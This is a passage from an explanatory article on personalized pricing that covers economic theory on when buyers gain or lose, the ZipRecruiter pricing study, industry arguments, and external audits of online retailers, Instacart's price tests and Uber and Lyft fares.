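V₁ to V_N are the surpluses of the N buyers. When r is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to buyers with little surplus. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for two buyers is the square root of the product of their surpluses. Suppose personalization changes two buyers' surpluses from $10 and $190 to $30 and $120. The ordinary average falls from $100 to $75, but the geometric mean rises from about $44 to $60.

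Compared with a price of $327, uncapped personalization lowers the ordinary average by 25%, raises the geometric mean by 1%, and raises the average with r = −1 by 39%. Someone who cares enough about inequality could therefore prefer it. Compared with $249, capped personalization lowers the geometric mean by 1% and raises only the r = −1 average, by 15%. Compared with $99, personalization lowers all three averages because it leaves each employer with less surplus than before.

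It is also debatable how much this kind of equality matters here. The typical employer that would pay more had about 20 employees, and the typical one that would pay less had about 10. The study has no data on the incomes of these firms' owners or employees.

### Why withholding data can leave buyers worse off

Buyers can do better when the seller knows more about them, as Dubé and Misra show with a small example. Six buyers value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, and supplying it costs almost nothing. The seller's best uniform price is $4, which leaves buyers with a surplus of $3. If the seller can identify only the $1 buyer, it charges that person $1 and everyone else $4, and the surplus stays at $3. If it can also identify the $2 and $3 buyers as a pair, but cannot tell them apart, it charges each of them $2. Both now buy, and buyers' surplus rises to $4. They would lose that gain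 under a rule that kept the seller from identifying the pair.

The example depends on the seller choosing $4 as the uniform price, though. A uniform price of $3 would bring in the same $12, and the seller prefers $4 only because supplying an extra unit has a tiny cost. At $3, buyers would have had a surplus of $6, and both kinds of personalization would have left them worse off.

To see what happens with real data, Dubé and Misra sorted ZipRecruiter's features into six groups: the state where the job was, job benefits, job category, employment type, company type and number of openings. They simulated 62 combinations of these groups. In each simulation, the system could set prices using only the features in that combination, but it could still use everything it had learned about demand, including how the permitted features are correlated with the forbidden ones.

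None of the 62 combinations gave buyers as much total surplus as the $327 uniform price. The best used only employment type and the number of openings, and it preserved 87% of that surplus. Using all six groups preserved 75%, and the worst combinations about 70%, so some restrictions left buyers with less than full personalization did. When the system could use only job category, for instance, surplus was more than $1 per employer lower than when it could also use employment type, company type and the number of openings. The extra features let the system find employers within a job category who would respond to a lower price, and these employers gained more from the price cuts than others lost from the increases. Letting the system use the job's state or category, however, reduced surplus.

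This is a reason to check which data a restriction covers, but it is weak evidence that buyers benefit from sharing more. Withholding the wrong data loses buyers around a dollar per employer in the article's highlighted examples, while even the best combination leaves them about $12 worse off than the uniform price. Total surplus also fell, on average across the simulations, as the number of feature groups rose. Banning all the features would have produced the $327 price and the highest total surplus. Dubé and Misra write that they are warning that some privacy rules could have unintended effects, not advocating personalization as a way to raise welfare.

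*Coarse Personalization* (2022) studies a different restriction, a limit on how many distinct offers a firm can make. It likewise finds that consumer surplus was highest when everybody got the same offer.

### How far the results apply

The buyers in this study were businesses, which are used to negotiating prices and may resent personalized ones less than shoppers do. They also had good reason to answer the form honestly, because a false description of the job would have brought them unsuitable candidates. A shopper who clears cookies or borrows a friend's account faces no such penalty. ZipRecruiter showed its prices only after registration, so employers could not easily discover that others paid less. Dubé and Misra acknowledge that customers might find out and object over time, and that their study would not capture this.

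The model also leaves out competitors. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no reaction from other recruitment sites, because every recommended price was higher than the old one and so would not start a price war. But higher prices can also help rivals win customers, and if several firms personalize prices, each may have to cut its prices for the buyers the others are trying to attract.

An online subscription costs almost nothing to supply, so ZipRecruiter can profit from a sale at nearly any price. A grocer that pays $3 for a product has far less room to discount it, so the share of buyers who gain from personalization could be quite different for groceries.

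## When buyers as a group gain or lose

Personalized prices would have reduced the total surplus of ZipRecruiter's customers, but that finding is about one firm and its data. Economists have also worked out more generally when buyers should gain or lose.

### The output test

The economist Richard Schmalensee in 1981 and Varian in 1985 showed that charging groups different prices can increase total gains (consumer surplus plus profit) only if the seller ends up selling more. The reason is easiest to see when each person buys at most one unit. Anyone who starts buying after the seller splits the market must value the product at less than the old uniform price, or they would have bought already. Anyone who stops buying values it at that price or more. Unless the newcomers outnumber the people who drop out, the product has moved to people who value it less.

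Higher sales are necessary for total gains to rise, but not sufficient. Eleven new buyers who value a product at $8 each add less value than is lost when ten buyers who valued it at $20 each leave. Even when total gains rise, they may all go to the seller. When the film seller charged all five buyers their full willingness to pay, sales rose from three to five and consumer surplus fell from $6 to zero.

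*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) works out what an outsider can conclude from prices and quantities alone. In one of its examples, scaled up to round numbers, a seller with no costs sells 100 units at $10. It then splits its customers into two groups and sells 70 units at $8 and 40 at $24. Sales rise by 10%, but buyers as a group are certainly worse off. The 40 people who pay $24 would all have bought at $10, so they lose $14 each, or $560 in total. The 70 who pay $8 gain at most $2 each, or $140 in total. Buyers therefore lose at least $420 whatever the demand curve looks like, and the paper's more exact method raises that minimum to $435.

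If the higher price is $12 instead of $24, buyers as a group certainly gain. The seller earns $480 from the high-price group at $12, so at most 48 people in that group would pay $10. If there were more, the seller would earn more by charging the group $10. At least 52 of the original 100 buyers must therefore be in the low-price group, where they save at least $104 in total. The others, at most 48 people, lose at most $2 each, or $96 in total. The seller also gains, since its revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,040.

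Thereze and Vaidya suggest that regulators could use such calculations to screen real cases. The method assumes that demand stayed the same and that the seller chose its most profitable prices both times. It also requires sales figures for each price, which outsiders rarely have.

### The range of possible outcomes

The effect on buyers also depends on how the seller's data sort them into groups. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, consider a seller with no rivals that charges each group its most profitable price. Three limits on the outcome are fairly obvious:

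- Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody has to buy.
- Profit cannot fall below the uniform-price profit, because the seller could ignore the groups and charge everyone the old price.
- Consumer surplus and profit together cannot exceed the total gains when everyone who values the product above its cost buys it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for each combination within these limits, some way of grouping the buyers achieves it. If u is consumer surplus, π is profit, π* is the uniform-price profit and w* is the largest possible total, the achievable combinations are those with u ≥ 0, π ≥ π* and u + π ≤ w*, which form a triangle on a graph. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a secondary proposition of the article, but this theorem still holds.

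In the article's leading example, equal numbers of buyers value a product at $1, $2 and $3, and supplying it costs nothing. Suppose there are 18 buyers, six of each kind. A uniform price of $1 or $3 earns $18, and a price of $2 earns $24, so the seller charges $2. The six buyers who value the product at $3 each gain $1 of surplus, and the six who value it at $1 don't buy. Averaged over all 18 buyers, profit is $4/3 and consumer surplus is $1/3.

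A formula restated by Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, gives a way to sort the same buyers into three groups that doubles their surplus:

| Group | Buyers at $1 | Buyers at $2 | Buyers at $3 | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $1 | $12 | $10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $2 | $6 | $2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $2 | $6 | $0 |
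| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | | $24 | $12 |

Everyone now buys. Profit is still $24, or $4/3 per buyer, while consumer surplus has risen from $6 to $12, or $2/3 per buyer. Group A contains so many $1 buyers that the seller cannot earn more from it by charging more than $1. Twelve sales at $1, six at $2 or four at $3 would each bring in $12. Buyers in the group who would pay more get the low price because the seller cannot tell them apart from the rest.

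The seller earns the same profit at several prices, so it could also charge groups A and B $3. Profit would still be $24, but only nine people would buy and consumer surplus would be zero. With the same data and the same profit for the seller, buyers can therefore get either their best or their worst outcome.

When two prices would earn the seller the same profit from a group, whoever designs the groups can break the tie by moving a few buyers with higher valuations elsewhere. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 buyers and a product that costs nothing to supply. Of these buyers, 49 value the product at $1 and 51 value it at $2. The most profitable uniform price is $2, which earns $102 and leaves buyers with no surplus. If three of the $2 buyers are put in their own group, the seller still charges them $2. The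 other 97 buyers would bring in $97 at a price of $1 and $96 at $2, so the seller charges them $1. Its total profit rises to $103, and buyers gain $48.

The most buyers can gain this way is the value of the sales that the uniform price prevented, because the seller's profit never falls below its old level. For the 18 buyers, those sales are worth $6, which is exactly what the three groups add to their surplus. When a seller without rivals already serves nearly everyone, buyers as a group have almost nothing to gain from personalization.

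### Why a seller would not choose the buyers' best groups

If the seller knew all 18 valuations, it would charge each person that amount, earn $36 and leave buyers with nothing. Pricing by groups A, B and C earns it only $24, the same as it would earn with no data. A seller would not pay for data that left its profit unchanged, and if it could learn which members of group A were keener, it would charge them more. A profit-maximizing algorithm therefore moves towards the corner of the triangle where the seller takes everything. With imperfect data it stops short of that corner, but buyers benefit only if the data happen to group keen and reluctant buyers in helpful proportions. ZipRecruiter's data did not do this in the simulations, whichever features the system was allowed to use.

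Someone other than the seller could choose the groups. Tekdir mentions platforms that decide which characteristics their sellers can use, data brokers that sell customer segments, and privacy regulators. They would need to know the demand curve to find the best groups, but Tekdir points out that they rarely do. Small errors can also sharply reduce buyers' surplus. If group A turned out to contain five $1 buyers instead of six, a price of $1 would bring in only $11. The seller would switch to $2 or $3, and the group's surplus would fall from $10 to $4 or to nothing.

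Buyers might also sort themselves into groups. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) analyses groupings in which no buyer wants to switch groups. The seller then earns only what it would under a uniform price, and buyers do no worse than they would under that price. Buyers willing to pay more stay out of the cheaper group because even a few more of them would raise its price. This arrangement is fragile, and it presumes that people know a good deal about who else is in each group.

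### When rivals bid prices down

A seller with competitors may have to cut its prices instead of raising them. Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street ten blocks long, with ten buyers on each block. Every buyer values the product at $20 more than it costs to supply and would pay $1 to avoid walking a block. If each shop sets a single price, both end up charging $10 above cost. A shop that raised its price by $1 would earn $50 more from its 50 customers but lose about five of them, worth $10 each, to its rival.

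Now suppose both shops set a price for each buyer. A buyer who lives two blocks from shop A and eight from shop B saves six blocks of walking by shopping at A. Shop B would drop its price to cost to win the sale, so A can charge this buyer up to $6 above cost. A buyer in the middle of the street pays cost, and one next door to either shop pays $10 above cost. Nobody pays more than before, and the average markup falls from $10 to $5.

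Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives analysed this kind of competition in 1988. The shops cannot easily avoid it, because each does better by personalizing its prices, regardless of what the other does, even though both earn less when both personalize than if neither did. The distance could also represent a buyer's preference for one brand or the trouble of opening a new account.

The result changes when many potential buyers go without. Suppose the people on the street value the product at only $4 above cost. Nobody will walk more than four blocks, so the shops no longer compete for the same customers. With single prices, each shop charges $2 above cost and sells to everyone within two blocks, and buyers get a total surplus of $40. With personalized prices, each shop sells to everyone within four blocks and charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Sales double, but the buyers'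 total surplus falls to zero.

In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) study a general model of competing sellers. They find that personalized pricing hurts sellers and helps buyers when a large share of potential buyers already buys, for instance because costs are low or there are many sellers. When the share is low, personalized pricing helps sellers and hurts buyers. This reverses the result for a single seller, whose customers could gain only if the uniform price kept some people from buying.

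The effect on buyers also depends on which sellers have the data to personalize prices. Rhodes and Zhou find that buyers can be worse off when only some sellers can personalize than when all or none can. Such a market might include a supermarket chain with a large loyalty programme and small grocers without one. Their 2022 draft also finds that buyers benefit from personalized pricing in the long run if new sellers can enter freely, because it then attracts the socially optimal number of sellers.

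### Buyers who do not compare offers

In the street example everyone considers both shops, but plenty of people have never switched their bank or energy supplier. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) builds on a model by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers (2019) with two sellers and two kinds of buyer. Captive buyers consider only one seller, and contested buyers choose whichever is cheaper. If the sellers can tell the two kinds apart, captive buyers pay the monopoly price, while competition drives the price for contested buyers down to cost.

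Armstrong and Vickers found that this hurts buyers as a group when the two sellers have similar numbers of captives. Total profit is the same with or without the data, but prices are more spread out with it, and the spread itself hurts buyers. Suppose that each person buys 2 − p units at a price of p dollars and that supply is free. If half pay the monopoly price of $1 and half pay nothing, profit averages $0.50 per person and consumer surplus averages $1.25. If everyone paid about $0.29, profit would be the same and consumer surplus would be about $1.46. Sellers without the data vary their prices unpredictably to avoid being undercut, so consumer surplus without the data falls between these two figures.

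When one seller has far more captive buyers than the other, personalization can help buyers. Without data, the larger seller often gives up on contested buyers and charges everyone the monopoly price, so its rival has less need to price low. Once the larger seller can offer contested buyers a separate price, it competes for them again. But Tekdir cites a 2026 result by Chen and colleagues that the grouping of buyers most profitable for the two sellers together always leaves buyers worse off than uniform pricing.

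### Sellers with similar algorithms

Competition also weakens when rivals' algorithms make the same mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers of the same product who each offer a buyer either the full price or a fixed discount. Each seller's algorithm predicts whether the buyer would pay the full price.

Suppose each algorithm is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a buyer who would pay the full price gets a discount from at least one seller 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If both sellers use the same algorithm, that falls to 20%, because they make the same errors. Sharing an algorithm also raises the chance that neither seller offers the discount to a buyer who can afford only the discounted price, from 4% (0.2²) to 20%. Jo and colleagues prove that buyers always lose as the errors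 become more correlated, provided both sellers keep following their algorithms' predictions.

Sellers may even accept worse predictions to use the same algorithm as a rival. If most buyers take the cheaper of two offers, a seller that charges the full price risks being undercut, and a shared algorithm removes that risk. In one of the model's cases, both sellers earn more from a shared algorithm that is right 60% of the time than from separate ones that are right 72% of the time.

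Jo and colleagues illustrated this with census data from California, using income above $50,000 as a stand-in for willingness to pay the full price. Two simulated sellers could each choose a simple statistical model or a more accurate one whose errors varied more between sellers. Under some combinations of prices and buyer behaviour, both earned more with the simple model. In those cases, however, they could also settle on the more accurate models, because neither gained by switching alone. The exercise shows that sellers could profit from similar algorithms without communicating, but it used no real prices. Rivals that buy data or software from the same vendor are an obvious place to look for the effect.

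### The industry's argument about poorer buyers

The industry association CCIA makes perhaps the most detailed public case that personalized pricing is good for buyers, especially poorer ones. Its *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025) begins with the people priced out by a uniform price, who are more likely to be poor. It presents a hypothetical single mother whose shopping app has data showing that she lives in a lower-income area, has bought no protein for two weeks, and responds to 25% discounts but not to 10% coupons. The app gives her a discount just large enough to make chicken affordable, and a higher price for a well-paid professional covers part of the cost. Since a dollar matters more to her than to the professional, such a transfer could be worthwhile even if buyers as a group lost a little.

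CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) answers critics who argued that a shopper willing to pay $2.65 for eggs gains nothing from a personalized price of $2.65. CCIA replies that real sellers have only noisy estimates of what a shopper will pay. A store that guesses slightly too low loses a few cents, while one that guesses slightly too high loses the sale, so many stores will price below their best guess. CCIA also argues that competition limits what a store can charge. Food retailers' net profit averages about 2%, and shoppers can shop elsewhere, so a store cannot extract more than the cost of switching. Rivals who target each other's customers with coupons can also end up in price wars, which CCIA says helps explain why some firms publicly commit to everyday low prices. It concludes that a ban on personalized pricing would largely be a ban on discounts.

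Much of this fits the theory. The critics' egg example assumes perfect information, and in the first version of the street example the cost of switching is what limits each price. But noisy estimates can also raise prices. When Dubé and Misra allowed for uncertainty in their model of ZipRecruiter's customers, the recommended uniform price went up. Net profit is also a poor guide to how much a grocer can vary its prices, because it is what remains after rent, wages and other overheads. CCIA's 2025 article treats higher sales as a sign that total gains have increased, but under the output test higher sales are only a necessary condition for that increase.

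A bigger problem is that CCIA's two main arguments are strongest in different markets. Personalized pricing can serve people whom a uniform price shuts out, which matters most where many people go without the product. But Rhodes and Zhou find that competing sellers gain and buyers lose in those markets. Price wars help buyers most where nearly everyone already buys. CCIA reasonably puts groceries in that category, but a uniform price shuts few people out of buying groceries.

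The lowest prices in a price war don't necessarily go to the poor. On a street with two shops, they go to the people in the middle, who can most easily use either one. The pricing software responds to how sensitive buyers are to price, and income is only one influence on that. Strack and Yang (2025) point out in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* that the group with the higher willingness to pay may be richer, or may be a disadvantaged group with worse alternatives. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how the office-supplies chain Staples charged less online to people who lived within 20 miles of a competing store. Its lower-income customers paid more on average, although Staples had apparently not intended this.

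The single mother could therefore get a discount because money is tight, or pay more because she has no car and only one shop within reach. CCIA's evidence does not settle which happens more often. Its figure that more than 60% of customers pay less comes from ZipRecruiter's business customers and holds only against the $327 baseline. Its studies of airlines, Uber and electricity mainly concern dynamic pricing.

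## What audits from outside have found

Few sellers let outsiders check whether they personalize prices, though ZipRecruiter did. For other sellers, researchers, journalists and regulators compare the prices that different shoppers see and try to work out why the prices differ.

### Why two shoppers see different prices

A higher price can come from dynamic pricing, a random price test or personal data, and the shopper's screen looks the same in each case. Two shoppers may also see different prices because an app has matched them with different branches of a shop, or because a large retailer's data centres are briefly out of sync.

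An auditor can rule out some of these causes by having real shoppers check the same product, in the same store, at the same moment. Timing, stock and the choice of store then can't explain a difference in price, and the seller's software is responding to shoppers with real histories. But real people differ in many ways at once, so if their prices differ, the auditor may be unable to tell which trait mattered, or whether the seller assigned the prices at random.

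Simulated shoppers allow a cleaner comparison. *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (2017) describes a price scanner that copies the browser fingerprints of real devices, which are the combinations of settings by which a site can recognize a computer. The scanner can imitate two machines that differ in only one setting, so a consistent price difference points to that setting as the cause. But a simulated shopper usually has little history, and a seller may show its standard price to a visitor it knows nothing about. A simulation that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence of how the seller treats its regular customers.

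With either design, the auditor needs to know how often prices differ for reasons unrelated to the shopper. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) measured this in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* by running two identical copies of one of their simulated shoppers. Suppose an auditor looks up 1,000 products at the same moment in two identical Firefox browsers and a Safari browser. If the two Firefox browsers show different prices for 8 products, while Firefox and Safari show different prices for 30, the choice of browser probably accounts for about 22 of the 30, though the auditor can't tell which 22.

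### Simulated shoppers run by AI agents

Simulated accounts have usually followed fixed scripts, such as clicking on the cheapest result every night. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the script with a language model that reads each item and decides what to do. The model plays a persona, which the researchers write from census data and a survey of political views. Several accounts share one persona but each give the platform a different age, gender or location.

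Let π be the persona's rule for behaving, Y the outcome the auditor measures, and s₀ and s₁ two versions of the visible detail, such as an age of 25 and an age of 55. The auditor wants to estimate

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

This is the average change in the outcome when the visible detail changes but the rule for behaving stays the same. Human volunteers aged 25 and 55 would also browse differently, so the auditor could not separate the platform's response to their age from its response to their browsing.

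The team tried the method on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024, using 1,120 accounts and 14 personas. Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it did change what some personas saw, in directions that varied from one persona to another. Similarly, if a shop charged some older buyers more and others less, a pricing audit could find no average gap between age groups even though every price was personalized.

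Morosini and colleagues audited a news feed, not prices. Applying their method to shops would require accounts with believable purchase histories. Hannak and colleagues could not create such histories for ordinary retailers because they would have had to buy and return physical goods.

### Audits from 2013 to 2018

For *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), 340 people used a browser extension that recorded the prices they saw while shopping. The researchers then checked prices at the shops with the most variation, using different locations and browser settings. At several retailers, prices for the same product varied by 10% to 30%, and in isolated cases one price was double another. Currency, shipping and tax did not appear to explain the differences. According to Hannak and colleagues, most of the personalization in this study varied with the shopper's location,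 and the researchers had not used duplicate control accounts.

Hannak and colleagues audited ten large American retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They paid 300 people $1 each to run searches through the researchers' server. For each search, the server ran the same search at the same moment from two browsers with no cookies. Differences between those two browsers' results measured the noise, and any differences beyond that in the participant's results counted as personalization.

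On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites had more, and prices there were higher on average for the volunteers than in the blank browsers. One hotel was priced at $633 for a volunteer and $565 in both blank browsers. The researchers reported personalization of prices or rankings on nine of the 16 sites (the paper's introduction gives eight). They could not tell what about the volunteers had triggered it, so they ran a second experiment with simulated accounts that differed in one feature at a time.

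| Site | Feature | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Being logged in | About 5% of hotels had different prices, on average $12 lower |
| Travelocity | Using an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were around $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Using an Android phone | About 6% of prices differed, by an average of $0.41 |
| Home Depot | Using any mobile browser | More expensive products ranked higher |
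| Expedia and Hotels.com | Belonging to a randomly assigned group | Some groups saw more expensive hotels ranked higher |
| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap hotels | The order changed, with no clear link to price |

Most of the price differences in this experiment were discounts, and Cheaptickets and Orbitz labelled theirs as members' prices. The team also tested whether spending habits affected prices. Every night for a week, some accounts booked expensive hotel rooms, averaging $329, while others booked cheap ones, averaging $108. The researchers found no sign that these histories changed the prices the accounts saw later.

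The Expedia results show why duplicate accounts are useful. The control account never matched its duplicate, but it consistently matched accounts with quite different settings. Expedia was testing steering by using cookies to divide visitors at random into three groups. When one simulated visitor deleted its cookies after every search, it kept moving between groups. Without the duplicate, the researchers might have concluded that Expedia was responding to a visitor's browser. They counted the practice as personalization because it depended on a cookie, but a randomly assigned group doesn't reflect what a visitor would pay.

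Four years later, the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) reported on a larger audit. In 2017, mystery shoppers visited 160 websites in eight countries, looking for televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets. They found that 61% of the sites personalized the order of results based on a shopper's past behaviour or how the shopper had reached the site. The share was 92% for airline tickets and 36% for televisions.

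When the shoppers compared identical products with and without personalization, prices differed in only 6% of cases, and the median difference was less than 1.6%. The Commission found no consistent or systematic personalized pricing, but it warned that the practice is hard to detect and that sellers' technology was developing quickly.

Other official studies also found little personalized pricing. A paper for the OECD (2018) cites British investigations covering 2012 and 2017 and a French one from 2014, none of which found personalized prices. The French result, however, concerned only prices based on IP addresses. In Germany, Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg's *Summary* of a study of 16 online retailers plus Amazon reports no evidence of personalized pricing at the great majority of them. Two retailers set prices by location, and prices on Amazon differed between devices.

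These audits mostly compared the prices on product and search pages. Hannak and colleagues left coupons for future work, so a shop that emailed each customer a different discount could have passed their test.

### The Instacart price tests

Instacart, a grocery delivery and pickup company, took almost 300 million orders in 2024. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests for retailers and food brands. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%, and told potential clients that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

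In September 2025, the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative investigated these tests with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers for five tests of their own, covering two Safeway stores in Washington, D.C., one Safeway in Seattle, and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio.

In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying. The fifth test took place in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway, where everyone shopped on their own device. Its results looked the same as those of the others, which makes the shoppers' locations an unlikely explanation for the price differences. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining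 193.

Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. High prices on some items partly offset low ones on others, so basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same groceries cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

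Most shoppers belonged to a group whose members saw identical prices for every item. The Saint Paul Target had seven such groups. About a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, while 5% saw the highest, $86.78. Either a price test with a handful of versions or software that sorted customers into a few segments would produce this pattern.

The researchers checked whether a shopper's demographics or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found no meaningful link. That is consistent with prices being assigned at random but doesn't prove it. The tests averaged fewer than 40 people each, and the researchers had not collected shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Instacart also holds data that a short survey would miss.

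Some differences affected only the apparent discount. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

### Where the $1,200 figure comes from

The investigation's most quoted number is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It starts from Instacart's own estimate that an adult's groceries cost $363 a month:

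$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

Seven per cent of that is $1,220, which is the difference between a household that always sees the highest total and one that always sees the lowest. This assumes that both households buy all their groceries through Instacart, that the tests run all year, and that the price gap on fewer than two dozen items applies to everything else they buy.

The $1,200 figure is the yearly difference between a household that always saw the highest prices and one that always saw the lowest. A household that moved at random between price groups would pay about $600 a year more than one that always saw the lowest, if the groups were spread evenly between the lowest and highest totals. But Instacart would not necessarily have charged everyone the lowest price without the tests. If it had charged the average test price instead, the household that moved between groups would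 on average have paid nothing extra. The calculation therefore cannot show whether the tests made groceries more expensive overall.

### Instacart's reply and the economists' objection

Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It described the tests as short-term, limited to ten retail partners, and similar to those shops have long run in physical stores. It added that most customers saw the standard price.

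The claim about ten partners did not cover Target, which said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. Instacart had been testing how large that charge should be.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, compares Instacart's denial with patents held by Instacart and Eversight. The patents mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income, and describe dividing customers into subpopulations. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". Companies often patent things they never build, so the patents are evidence of what Instacart considered possible, but the price data are better evidence of what it did. Those data showed no link between prices and personal traits.

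Gardner and Gedye also respond to Instacart's claim that most customers saw the standard price, noting that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle store alone, and it doesn't contradict the claim, because the standard price need not be the lowest. In the same store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers. At the Target in North Canton, by contrast, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest totals.

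The economist Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, argues that the investigators found an ordinary experiment and described it as if an algorithm had profiled people. A seller that sets prices at random is not charging people according to what they would pay. Albrecht says the study found nothing to contradict Instacart's account, but doesn't insist that the account is true.

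Albrecht adds that shoppers can benefit when prices vary but their average stays the same. Suppose a shopper buys 2 − p units of something at a price of p dollars. At a constant price of $1, the shopper buys one unit and has a surplus of $0.50. If the price is $0.50 half the time and $1.50 half the time, the surplus averages about $0.63, because the shopper buys three times as much at the lower price. This example holds the average price fixed, whereas the model by Armstrong and Vickers, in which a similar spread hurt buyers, holds the sellers' profit fixed.

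The gain disappears for someone who buys one box of cereal a week whatever the price. The gain also doesn't account for how the seller uses the results. ZipRecruiter's price test was random too, and afterwards the company raised its standard price from $99 to $249. A grocer has more competitors and less room to raise prices, but it would still run such a test to find the prices that earn it more.

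The investigators published their findings on December 9, 2025. Within two weeks, at least twelve members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters had reported an FTC investigation, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately and that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers had been able to use the testing service since 2023, and Instacart would not say how many customers the tests had affected, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

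Although the random tests have stopped, Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts. It had told the investigators that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, so these discounts are the part of its business closest to personalized pricing.

### Uber and Lyft fares in 2026

Ride-hailing is harder to audit than groceries because fares can change within seconds. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. They compared fares remotely on 30 routes in 17 states. Each group priced the same trip within about six minutes, often within the same minute. Volunteers also took rides in Portland, Oregon.

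On every remote route, riders saw at least two groups of prices 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers would have paid roughly $40, while seven saw fares below $31 and a few saw fares of around $50 to $65.

Consumer Reports questioned whether market conditions alone could explain such large gaps, though it did not dispute the companies' statements that they don't personalize base fares. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that market conditions could, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers change constantly, and phones lying side by side can report different locations. A screenshot's timestamp shows only the minute it was taken, and Uber briefly holds each rider's fare, so two screenshots from the same minute may show fares from different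 moments. Uber and Lyft also argued that dozens of people checking one route could have looked like a surge in demand. Experts who spoke to Consumer Reports doubted that so few people could have had much effect in large cities.

Consumer Reports did not control for driver supply, routing or the precision of phone locations, because it could not see those data. It also did not report a control like Hannak and colleagues' twin accounts, which would have shown how much fares differed between identical riders.

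Uber also complained that the gap between the highest and lowest prices depends heavily on outliers, and a later correction supports this. Uber re-identified the volunteers from anonymized data and found three errors. One volunteer had looked up more expensive reserved trips by mistake. Removing that person's five fares lowered the median gap across all 30 routes from 49.8% to 42.4%.

Discounts explain much of the remaining disagreement. On two routes, Consumer Reports could compare riders who captured their fares in the same minute:

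| Trip | Riders | Fares before discounts | Fares after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix area, 5:47 p.m. | 18 | about $55 to $60 | $41.21 to $56.96 |
| Lyft, Atlanta, 8:26 p.m. | 37 | $12.92 to $14.99 | $2.28 to $14.99 |

In Phoenix, the highest fare was about 9% above the lowest before discounts and 38% above it after discounts. Uber likewise says that more than 80% of the fares before discounts in the data it received were within 5% of the median. But passengers pay the fare after discounts, and both companies acknowledge using personal data for promotions. Neither gave Consumer Reports a full list of the factors involved.

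Uber told CBS News that it "does not personalize prices, period". That can be true of base fares, but a discount that depends on a rider's data is a form of personalized pricing. The audit cannot show how much of the variation in discounts came from personal data, because the volunteers could not know why they received a discount.

Some of the discounts may not have saved riders anything. On one Florida route, the Uber app crossed out a fare of $82.08 and offered $65.95, while 40 other riders saw almost exactly $65.95. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of all advertised discounts to be fake in this way. Uber replied that another rider's fare cannot serve as the true original price because conditions differ between requests. It also said that the banner "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares, not a promotion. M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge pricing,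 disagreed with Uber about the original price and thought the clusters of similar fares revealed a baseline.

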